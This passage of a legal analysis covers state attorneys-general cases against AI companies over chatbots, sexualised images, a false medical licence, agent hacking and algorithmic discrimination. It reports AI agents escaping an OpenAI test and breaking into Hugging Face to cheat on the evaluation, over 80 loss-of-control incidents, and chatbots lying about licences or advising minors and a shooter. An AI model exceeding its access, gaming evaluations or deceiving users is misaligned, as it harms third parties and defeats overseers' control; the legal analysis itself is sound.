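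Character.AI may also defend itself on free-speech grounds and under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. Kentucky's theory appears untested in court. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) presented the complaint as a model for other AGs, but other states may copy it long before anyone knows whether it works.

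### Snapchat's My AI in Utah and West Virginia

Utah AG Derek Brown sued Snap, the company that runs Snapchat, on 30 June 2025 on behalf of the state and its Division of Consumer Protection. The suit covers Snapchat's design as a whole, including disappearing messages, location sharing and My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology. Snap gave My AI to all Snapchat users in spring 2023 without their asking for it, whereas people go to Character.AI to talk to a chatbot. According to the Division's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), My AI sits at the top of a user's chats, above their real friends, and nobody can remove it from the app.

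Utah has an advantage over Kentucky because it ran its own tests. Snap's My AI kept chatting with a test user who claimed to be 12 and then 8, and asked the supposed eight-year-old about hobbies. It advised a supposed 15-year-old on flirting with an adult teacher, and described itself as "safe to use" to a 15-year-old's account. Investigators could skip the opening disclaimer by restarting the app. Utah also cites a *Washington Post* test from March 2023 in which My AI helped a supposed 15-year-old hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Snap released My AI to everyone within about two months of that test.

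These tests show that My AI could give such answers to accounts that Snap should have treated as children's, but not how often it gave them to real children or what happened afterwards. Snap could also object that investigators steered the conversations, although teenagers do this too.

Utah's act has no unfairness claim, so the state calls it unconscionable to launch a product with known risks in order to drive engagement and profit. This claim doesn't require formally weighing injury against benefits, but it depends more on evidence of what Snap knew. Much of that evidence was blacked out at first, but Utah later published most of it. Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted* reports that the state called the AI rollout "reckless". Utah also pleads deception, because Snap had told the US Senate that it programmed My AI to follow its Community Guidelines and to consider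 a user's age group.

Snap said publicly that it "has no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters" and had built in safety features from the start, KPCW (2025) reported. It had sued Brown and the head of the consumer agency in federal court on 19 June 2025, eleven days before Utah filed, arguing that the state's enforcement violated the First Amendment. Judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's case on 24 March 2026. She declined to interfere with a pending state enforcement case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). She also found no bad faith in Utah's suit, according to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026).

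Parrish's decision leaves the merits to the state court, which has issued no reported ruling on them. Another case in that court is mildly encouraging for Utah. Judge Richard Daynes refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok lured children into addictive use and misled them about safety, according to the Utah Attorney General's *Utah Court Denies TikTok's Motion to Dismiss*. TikTok's recommendations differ from a chatbot, but the basic objection to the design is similar.

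West Virginia AG JB McCuskey filed his own suit against Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that he also relies on the *Washington Post* tests and objects that Snap first tried My AI on paying subscribers, thousands of them teenagers. The *Post* tests date from 2023, so McCuskey will need newer evidence if he wants an injunction.

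### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, users had Grok, xAI's model, "undress" women and children in photographs, so the people harmed were often not users themselves. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action From xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 in total. The count covers suggestive images in general, so some may have shown adults who had consented or people who don't exist.

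Unfairness law fits this better than deception law, since xAI did not have to mislead the woman in the photograph to injure her. She could not reasonably avoid the harm, because she had no say in whether a stranger used Grok, and it is hard to see a benefit that would outweigh her injury. A company might argue that she is not its consumer. The FTC and Nevada overcame a similar difficulty in 2018, when they won a court order to shut down a "revenge porn" site that had published intimate pictures without consent. However, that site published the pictures itself, while Grok makes them at a user's request.

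In late January, 35 AGs from both parties wrote to xAI. California had already opened an investigation and sent its cease and desist letter. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* names Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania as the leaders. The AGs acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that "bad actors" were involved, but argued that xAI had built explicit content into its models as "a feature, not a bug" and made the images easy to produce. If they can prove this, xAI will find it harder to blame only its users.

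The AGs asked how xAI would stop Grok from making such images, delete existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also wanted everyone on X, Musk's social network, to be able to stop Grok from editing their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. The AGs wanted more than the limits X had already announced on Grok's editing of pictures of real people, but their letter could not compel xAI to act.

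Minnesota got a clearer result with a law written specifically to ban "nudification" technology. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that xAI asked a federal court to block the ban and the judge refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. The ruling did not uphold an unfairness claim, but it suggests that a court asked to stop such images would take the harm seriously.

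### When a chatbot claims a medical licence

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI is much smaller than Kentucky's and concerns a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator found the character by searching for "psychiatry", and told it that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

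Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so, for example by using the title of physician. The state does not have to prove injury or weigh it against benefits, which makes this claim much simpler than one for unfairness. If the court finds a violation, it must order the offender to stop. But the remedy is also more limited, as Pennsylvania is asking only for such an order, with no penalties or refunds.

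Benesch wrongly credits this action to Pennsylvania's AG. The State Board of Medicine filed it on 1 May 2026, through lawyers at the Department of State, which is part of Governor Josh Shapiro's administration. The AG, Dave Sunday, is separately elected and is not a party. According to Fortune (2026), Shapiro's administration called it a "first of its kind enforcement action" by a governor. The action should therefore not count as an example of AGs leading on AI, though licensing boards elsewhere could copy it.

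A chatbot is not a person and cannot hold a licence, so the state has to attribute Emilie's words to Character Technologies. It argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to pose as a licensed doctor. The petition does not identify who created Emilie, and users create many of the site's characters. If a user wrote her profile, the company could argue that the user, rather than the company, held her forth as a doctor. That argument would not account for the licence number, which the company's model generated during the chat. The accusation of holding forth also looks stronger than one of actually practising medicine, because Emilie offered to do an assessment but did not carry one out or prescribe anything.

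No ruling has been reported. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes similar conversations with characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. All five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. The reporter had chosen or created doctor characters and asked them for a diagnosis, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users see such claims. But it suggests that an order against Character.AI alone would leave much of the problem in place.

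The legislatures of Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### A fictional doctor with a disclaimer

Pennsylvania's petition does not mention disclaimers, but Character.AI is likely to rely on them. In December 2024 the company announced clearer notices that its characters are not real people, and a stronger warning against relying on characters with titles such as "therapist" or "doctor" for professional advice. A user could therefore see a character claim to be a licensed psychiatrist on the same screen as a notice that everything the character says is made up.

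The disclaimer helps the company considerably under deception law because it is plain, always visible and close to the false claim. It may not be enough, because a specific answer to a direct question can outweigh a general notice. Character.AI's help pages address users who suspect that a real person is typing, so the company knows that some are confused. Teenagers may be more easily confused, since the American Psychological Association warns in an advisory cited by Kentucky that they are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them.

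Under the unfairness test, the disclaimer matters mainly to whether the user could have avoided harm. An adult who reads it and plays along has probably suffered no harm, but someone in a crisis who puts off seeing a real doctor may have suffered serious harm. A disclaimer that they had stopped noticing would be a weak defence.

Licensing law is the most difficult. Pennsylvania need not show that anyone believed Emilie, which makes the disclaimer less useful. But "holding forth" can hardly cover every fictional doctor, because then an actor in a hospital drama would be breaking the law. "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and a judge could reasonably see the exchange as a game that the investigator chose to play. However, an actor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms and offer them an assessment.

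The licence number is the worst fact for the company. A user who asks for it may be adding detail to the story or checking whether the doctor is real, and the software cannot reliably distinguish the two. But the company could let characters play doctors and make them drop the role whenever someone asks about credentials or describes what seems to be a real illness. An order requiring this would address most of what Pennsylvania's investigator found while still allowing fictional doctors.

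## Public nuisance and criminal law

Consumer-protection law works best when the people harmed bought or used the product. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. On 16 November, California AG Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. One of his two claims is public nuisance, a centuries-old idea that states have used in recent decades against tobacco and opioid companies. Florida's AG is investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime when ChatGPT answered an accused gunman's questions.

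### What a public nuisance is

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as blocking a highway or polluting a river. If a factory's fumes damage only one neighbour's crops, that is a private nuisance, and the neighbour has to sue. California's Civil Code calls a nuisance public when it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time.

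A state usually has to prove that the defendant caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. Some states also require proof that the defendant controlled whatever did the damage. Courts decide what is unreasonable mainly by comparing the seriousness of the harm with the usefulness of the conduct. It also counts against a defendant if the conduct broke another law or had lasting effects.

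The main remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance at the defendant's expense. In 2017, for example, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for cleaning up lead paint in old homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it poisoned children. The court limited the clean-up to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Because abatement money pays to remove a hazard, not to compensate the people it has already hurt, the government does not have to prove what each of them lost.

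### Tobacco, opioids and e-cigarettes

Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco industry in 1994, arguing among other things that cigarettes were a public nuisance that burdened the state's health budget. Other states filed their own suits, and in 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Because nearly every case settled, judges rarely ruled on the nuisance claims, though a federal judge in Texas rejected that state's claim in 1997.

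The opioid suits produced more rulings. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its marketing of painkillers, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021. Two Ohio counties won $650 million from pharmacy chains, then lost it after Ohio's supreme court held in 2024 that a product-liability statute barred such claims. But in 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco, applying California law, found Walgreens liable for a nuisance in the city. Opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion nationally, so governments have gained much more money from settlements than from final judgments. E-cigarette suits have also brought in money through settlements. Minnesota took Juul to trial in 2023 on nuisance and other claims, and the company settled for $60.5 million before a verdict.

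Courts that refused to extend nuisance law gave similar reasons. In 2004, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claim against gun makers and dealers, doubting that the public has a right to be free from the threat that someone will misuse a lawful product. Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a verdict against lead-paint makers in 2008 because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children, and because many private injuries do not amount to a violation of a public right. Oklahoma's supreme court made both points in an opioid case, and worried that manufacturers would face endless liability for products they had sold long before.

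### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them reached the public internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents were looking for information to help them cheat on the evaluation, and found it, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, taking around 17,600 separate actions over roughly two and a half days.

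The attack's duration may matter more than the number of agents, because two and a half days is long enough for someone to notice the agents and switch them off. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had already missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

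California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says these incidents involved access to outside networks and websites. The complaint describes a few, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health records and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The press had reported several of the incidents by September, so it is doubtful that all of them were undisclosed, as Mills (2026) claims in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

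If the state has reported the admission correctly, OpenAI will find the number hard to dispute. It is much less clear how serious the 80 were, because they could include minor lapses, such as an agent opening a website it should have left alone, as well as serious attacks.

### California's claims and OpenAI's reply

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. His suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A public-interest law group had already sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

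Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public. California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, a published set of safety rules.

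California's other claim is public nuisance, which adds abatement, meaning measures to end the nuisance, to the penalties available under the competition law. The state also wants an injunction that would change how OpenAI develops and tests models, and disgorgement of money made from unlawful conduct. The disgorgement amount would be difficult to calculate, since it would depend on how much OpenAI made from a failed internal test.

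Each defendant faces penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum for the two defendants would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted instead, the maximum would be 17,600 × 2 × $2,500 = $88 million. OpenAI could afford either sum, so the injunction is the greater threat to it.

In its suit, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and withholding details of the full set of incidents, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Bonta's office opened the formal investigation in September and sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena sought details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing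 cybersecurity incident notices*. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). Bonta sees obstruction, but a court might see ordinary negotiation, because the subpoena was so broad and he sued less than seven weeks after serving it. He may get the records anyway, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

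OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A separate suit by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX lends this some support. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, for example, that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who issued New Jersey's guidance on discriminatory software when he was the state's AG. But OpenAI's point is weak as a legal defence, because a defendant usually cannot escape liability by showing that others broke the same law.

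The company's practical changes may help it more. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing of models. A defendant in California has 30 days after receiving a lawsuit to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not due until mid-December at the earliest. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true or amount to a nuisance.

### The nuisance argument, step by step

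California's nuisance claim depends on four premises:

1. The public has a common right that OpenAI's testing interfered with.
2. The interference was unreasonable.
3. OpenAI caused it.
4. OpenAI controlled the agents, or at least created the danger.

The public right is probably the hardest to establish. The July attack had one main victim, and Hugging Face can sue over its own losses. California replies that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is at risk, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. But most of the internet consists of privately owned computers. A right not to have one's computer hacked looks like a private right that many people hold, and Rhode Island's court said that such rights did not count. California's courts may be more receptive, because the appeals court in the lead-paint case treated housing as an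 essential community resource, like water and electricity. Bonta can argue the same about the internet.

He has also warned that agents could interfere with power grids and hospitals. The complaint describes no past incident on that scale. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before it does damage, but it will want evidence that the threat is real. The 80 incidents could therefore be more important to the case than the one well-known attack.

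OpenAI has a good argument that the interference was not unreasonable. Somebody has to test whether a model can hack before the public gets it, and companies may test less if courts punish accidents during such tests. Bonta objects only to how OpenAI tested. He alleges that it deliberately left its experimental models without protections that its public models have, and then failed to monitor the experimental models closely. OpenAI may answer that it cannot measure a model's capabilities while safeguards limit it. That would explain the missing protections, but not any failure to monitor the models.

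The state's best evidence is likely to be OpenAI's own framework, because it shows what the company itself thought was necessary. But if breaking its own safety rules can be used against a company in court, the company has a reason to write weaker ones.

Causation is easier for California to prove than it was for plaintiffs in the opioid cases, where doctors, pharmacists and dealers stood between the manufacturer and the person who became addicted. OpenAI ran these agents itself. It could argue that it did not foresee what they would do, but the state points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A human criminal's free choice can sometimes relieve a careless company of responsibility for a crime, but a court is unlikely to treat an AI agent's choices the same way because the agent is not a legal person.

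In nuisance cases, courts consider control mostly to avoid blaming a company for what other people do with something it has sold. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models and could have shut them down if it had noticed, so the state's repeated accusation that OpenAI lost control may hurt its case less than it appears to. California law also requires less of the state on control than Rhode Island's does. A California appeals court held in 2004 that the critical question is whether the defendant created or helped create the nuisance, even if the defendant can no longer end it.

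Even if Bonta establishes all this, California must also show that the danger continues, because the July attack is over and the judge needs something to abate. California notes in its complaint that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. The pause was short, but OpenAI may have fixed the main problems by then, and the public has no way to check.

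### Testing a model and selling one

Florida's Attorney General also brings a nuisance count in the state's civil suit against OpenAI, asking the court to abate "a dangerous public nuisance". Because that count concerns ChatGPT, a product that people choose to use, OpenAI can raise the objection that defeated the claims over guns and opioids, which is that nuisance law should not replace the ordinary rules on defective products. California's claim mostly avoids this objection because OpenAI was still running the models on its own systems. It most closely resembles older cases in which people who stored explosives near a town were liable even though nobody had bought anything.

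Several defences that chatbot companies rely on also matter less. OpenAI cannot say that Hugging Face accepted its terms of use or ignored a disclaimer. Free speech is a plausible defence for a chatbot's answers, but hacking a company's computers is not protected speech. The unfair-competition claim is a partial exception, since it depends on what OpenAI told the public about its testing.

A claim over testing is harder to investigate than one over a released product, which investigators can try themselves, as Utah's did with Snapchat's chatbot. They cannot try an unreleased model, and most of the evidence about how OpenAI tested it is inside the company, so the subpoena dispute matters to the case. The order California wants is also more intrusive. A company can offer a different version of a chatbot in one state, but it develops each new model once for the whole world, so a San Francisco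 judge could end up setting testing rules for models used worldwide.

Other AGs have not always distinguished between testing a model and releasing it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of AGs said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July. According to California, the agents escaped from a test. If so, a claim that depends on OpenAI having put a product on the market would fail.

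### Florida's criminal investigation

The investigation concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which is also part of the state's civil suit. The gunman killed two people and injured five or six others (news reports differ). Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner. A year later he was awaiting trial on charges of murder and attempted murder, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). Florida AG James Uthmeier opened an inquiry into ChatGPT in early April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026) reported that his office would not say at first whether the inquiry was civil or criminal.

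On 21 April, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that his investigation into OpenAI was now a criminal one. Prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs of Ikner, who is accused of the Florida State University shooting, and said they showed ChatGPT advising him on weapons and timing. If ChatGPT were a person, Uthmeier said, "it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. His prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies on training its model to handle users' threats to harm themselves or others, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the crime.

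Uthmeier's comparison relies on a rule, shared by Florida and other states, that someone who helps or advises a criminal can be guilty of the same crime if they intended it to happen. But ChatGPT is not a legal person, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or someone who works there. A corporation can commit crimes under Florida law, but it acts only through people, so prosecutors would generally have to tie the offence to what particular employees or executives did and knew in the course of their work. They would also have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in a civil suit the state usually needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

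Intent is the main obstacle. The people who trained ChatGPT had presumably never heard of Ikner, and an automatic answer in a conversation that nobody at OpenAI read does not show that anyone there wanted a shooting. The case would be very different if an employee had seen the conversation and understood the plan. British Columbia's government makes a related accusation in a lawsuit over a school shooting in Canada, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

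Manslaughter by "culpable negligence" would suit the facts better than murder because it requires reckless disregard for human life, but no intent to kill. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI knew ChatGPT might help people plan violence and offered it to the public anyway. They would still have to show that ChatGPT's answers caused the deaths. OpenAI could reply that the gunman decided to shoot, and that he could have found the same information elsewhere.

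Florida has prosecuted a company over deaths before. In 1999 state prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft-maintenance firm, with murder and manslaughter over a 1996 crash that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste. In California, the power company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started. Neither case involved a third person who deliberately killed the victims.

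A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction would mostly mean a fine and damage to its reputation. Florida's basic maximum fine for the most serious felonies is $15,000, although a court can impose up to double what the offender gained or the victim lost. Uthmeier could plausibly win far more money in his civil suit.

On 8 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests he has doubts about how far existing law reaches. A new offence could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The investigation was still under way that day (Rohrer 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), and no charges against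 OpenAI had been reported by early December.

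## Discrimination by automated decisions

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI may fail for lack of proof of intent, but in many states an employer, landlord or lender can break civil-rights law with a rule that nobody meant to be unfair. That makes civil-rights law well suited to cases about software, but AGs have used it against AI much less than consumer-protection law. The clearest example of its use is Massachusetts's $2.5 million settlement with a student lender in July 2025. Federal agencies have been abandoning claims that don't depend on intent.

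### Intent and effect

Intentional discrimination means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face unjustifiably harms a protected group, whatever the intent. A minimum height for police officers applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men, so it could be unlawful if officers don't need to be that tall.

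A company can use software to discriminate intentionally. Fox Rothschild's *It's Illegal to Discriminate, So It's Also Illegal to Discriminate Using AI* (2025) gives the example of a landlord who runs a screening algorithm only on Black applicants. But most biased software is probably biased by accident. A developer trains a model on past decisions or data about current employees, and the model picks up patterns that correlate with race or sex. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) describe a computer science company whose staff are mostly white men. A hiring tool trained on data about those employees may give a lower score to a résumé that lists "women's field hockey" instead of "football". Nobody at the company wrote a rule against women, so an AG who had to prove intent would probably lose.

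The people who build a model may not know that it is biased. Federal agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that developers have a harder time telling whether a system is fair when it is opaque.

AI can also reduce discrimination. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, accepts that a tool that measures skills accurately might be better than an interviewer who relies on stereotypes. A model with some bias could still be less biased than the people it replaces, so it matters what a court compares it with.

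### Who has to prove what

A disparate-impact case over hiring usually has three steps:

1. The AG or other plaintiff shows that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

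New Jersey follows these steps for employment, but in housing and home lending it requires the company to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The difference can decide a case when neither side has good evidence about the alternatives. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the state justified the requirement partly on the grounds that claimants have difficulty seeing how lenders' automated tools work.

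Both sides in a discrimination case need data. Under New Jersey's rules, a woman could not win by saying she knows women who were turned down and men who were hired, but she could use the selection rates for each sex.

### What an approval ratio proves

Suppose a lender's model makes these decisions about two groups of applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
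| Approved | 600 | 210 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% |

Group B's approval rate is 0.70 times group A's (42/60). Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb and was designed for hiring, but lenders often use it too.

With this many applicants, the gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The evidence would be much weaker with fewer applicants. If the model approved 12 of 20 applicants from group A and 8 of 20 from group B, the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.67, but a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if every applicant had the same 50% chance of approval.

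The ratio also depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 96% of group A and 90% of group B has an approval ratio of 0.94, which is close to parity, but it refuses people in group B two and a half times as often as people in group A.

None of these ratios explains why a gap exists. In the original example, suppose the model approves 80% of higher-income applicants and 30% of lower-income applicants, whatever their group. If 600 people in group A and 120 in group B have higher incomes, the results are exactly those in the table:

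- Group A: 80% of 600 plus 30% of 400 = 480 + 120 = 600 approvals
- Group B: 80% of 120 plus 30% of 380 = 96 + 114 = 210 approvals

The entire gap comes from income. This is good evidence against intentional discrimination, but it does not defeat a disparate-impact claim. The lender still has to justify its use of income, and may well succeed, because people with higher incomes are generally more likely to repay.

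The AG might then propose a model that also considers the money moving through an applicant's bank account. Suppose this model would approve 58% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.86, but raise the default rate from 4% to 4.1%. The lender wins if the law requires an alternative to be equally effective, but the AG could win if the law allows a slightly less effective one.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

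Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, used models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. Massachusetts AG Andrea Campbell objected to two of its criteria, according to her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

One variable in the model was the "Cohort Default Rate", the average default rate among borrowers from a particular college. Campbell's office alleged that using this rate lowered approvals and worsened terms for one loan product, and was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The variable is neutral on its face and probably helps predict defaults, but it can count against a graduate with a good job and a clean credit record because other people from the same college did not repay their loans.

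The other was a "Knockout Rule" that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. This is a different problem because the rule used the status directly instead of a neutral substitute. Federal rules let lenders consider immigration status to some extent, so the state presumably objected to making it an automatic bar.

Campbell's office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and trained them on arbitrary human decisions. If the underwriters were biased, a model trained on their decisions could repeat that bias on every application. The company allegedly sent inaccurate explanations to people it rejected, which would have made it harder for them to discover these problems.

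The state relied on the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*. Consumer-protection law let Campbell treat the failure to test as itself an unfair practice. An AG who took that claim to court might not need a precise approval ratio, but a judge would probably want some evidence that testing would have found a problem.

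Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and stop using both criteria. It also has to set up a detailed AI governance structure, maintain written policies on using AI lawfully, and report regularly to the AG. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) says that Campbell sued the company, but the two sides settled through an assurance of discontinuance, and no judge decided whether the models were unlawful. The AG's announcement gives no approval rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the alleged disparity was.

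### New Jersey's rules

New Jersey's rules took effect on 15 December 2025 and cover employment, housing, lending, contracting and public accommodations. The state's AG can enforce them by suing or by filing a complaint with the Division on Civil Rights, which wrote the rules.

Under the rules, an employer that uses a hiring tool without adequate testing risks liability if the tool harms a protected group. For example, software that judges personality from facial expressions may misread people with darker skin or disabilities if the developer tested it mostly on white people without disabilities. A tool that screens applicants by schedule must let them ask for an accommodation, because someone who cannot work on Saturdays may be observing a religious day of rest.

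A company that buys a tool must take reasonable steps to make sure the tool complies. It may still be liable if those steps fail, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's reading of the rules. The state can also challenge a practice that a company has announced but not yet started, if there is evidence of the harm it will do, so an AG could in principle stop a biased model before it rejects anyone.

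The state originally proposed requiring a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective", then removed those words. In its adoption notice, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights explained that an alternative can qualify even if it costs somewhat more or is less efficient. The lender in the example above might therefore have to accept the slightly higher default rate.

Bankers complained that the new standards would be expensive. The Division replied that the rules only codify existing law. That claim has some support, since a New Jersey appeals court in 2004 required a defendant in a housing case to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would work. But a detailed written standard is much easier to enforce. Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, also presented the rules as a response to federal efforts to dismantle disparate-impact protections, according to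 Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025).

### Why AGs have brought so few cases

In 2026 AGs announced few, if any, enforcement cases like Earnest over AI in hiring, housing, lending or health care, and mostly produced rules and guidance. Private plaintiffs have been more active. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle a class action by renters in Massachusetts. In 2025 a federal judge in California let an age discrimination suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, proceed as a nationwide collective action.

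The main obstacle to enforcement is that these decisions are hard to see. A parent can read a child's conversation with a chatbot, and an investigator can open an account and test the chatbot directly. But a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether software was involved, let alone how it scored the other applicants. An attorney general can get the scoring records through a civil investigative demand, but needs some reason to send one.

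Lenders' records may also omit race, because federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it except for mortgages. Investigators therefore often have to estimate it from names and addresses, which works reasonably well for large groups but badly for individuals. In health care, an AG would need patients' records as well as the model's outputs, because a difference in treatment might reflect a difference in illness.

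Another reason is that in some states discrimination complaints go mainly to an agency outside the AG's office, such as California's Civil Rights Department or New York's Division of Human Rights. New Jersey's civil rights division is part of the AG's department, which may help explain why that state has done so much.

Party politics probably matters too. Republican AGs brought most of the state suits against OpenAI, but none joined the multistate guidance on discrimination. AGs are therefore less likely to form large bipartisan coalitions over disparate impact than over chatbots, where they have already done so.

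### The federal retreat

Federal agencies used to do much of this work. President Trump ordered them to stop using disparate impact in Executive Order 14281, on 23 April 2025, and they have gone a long way towards doing so:

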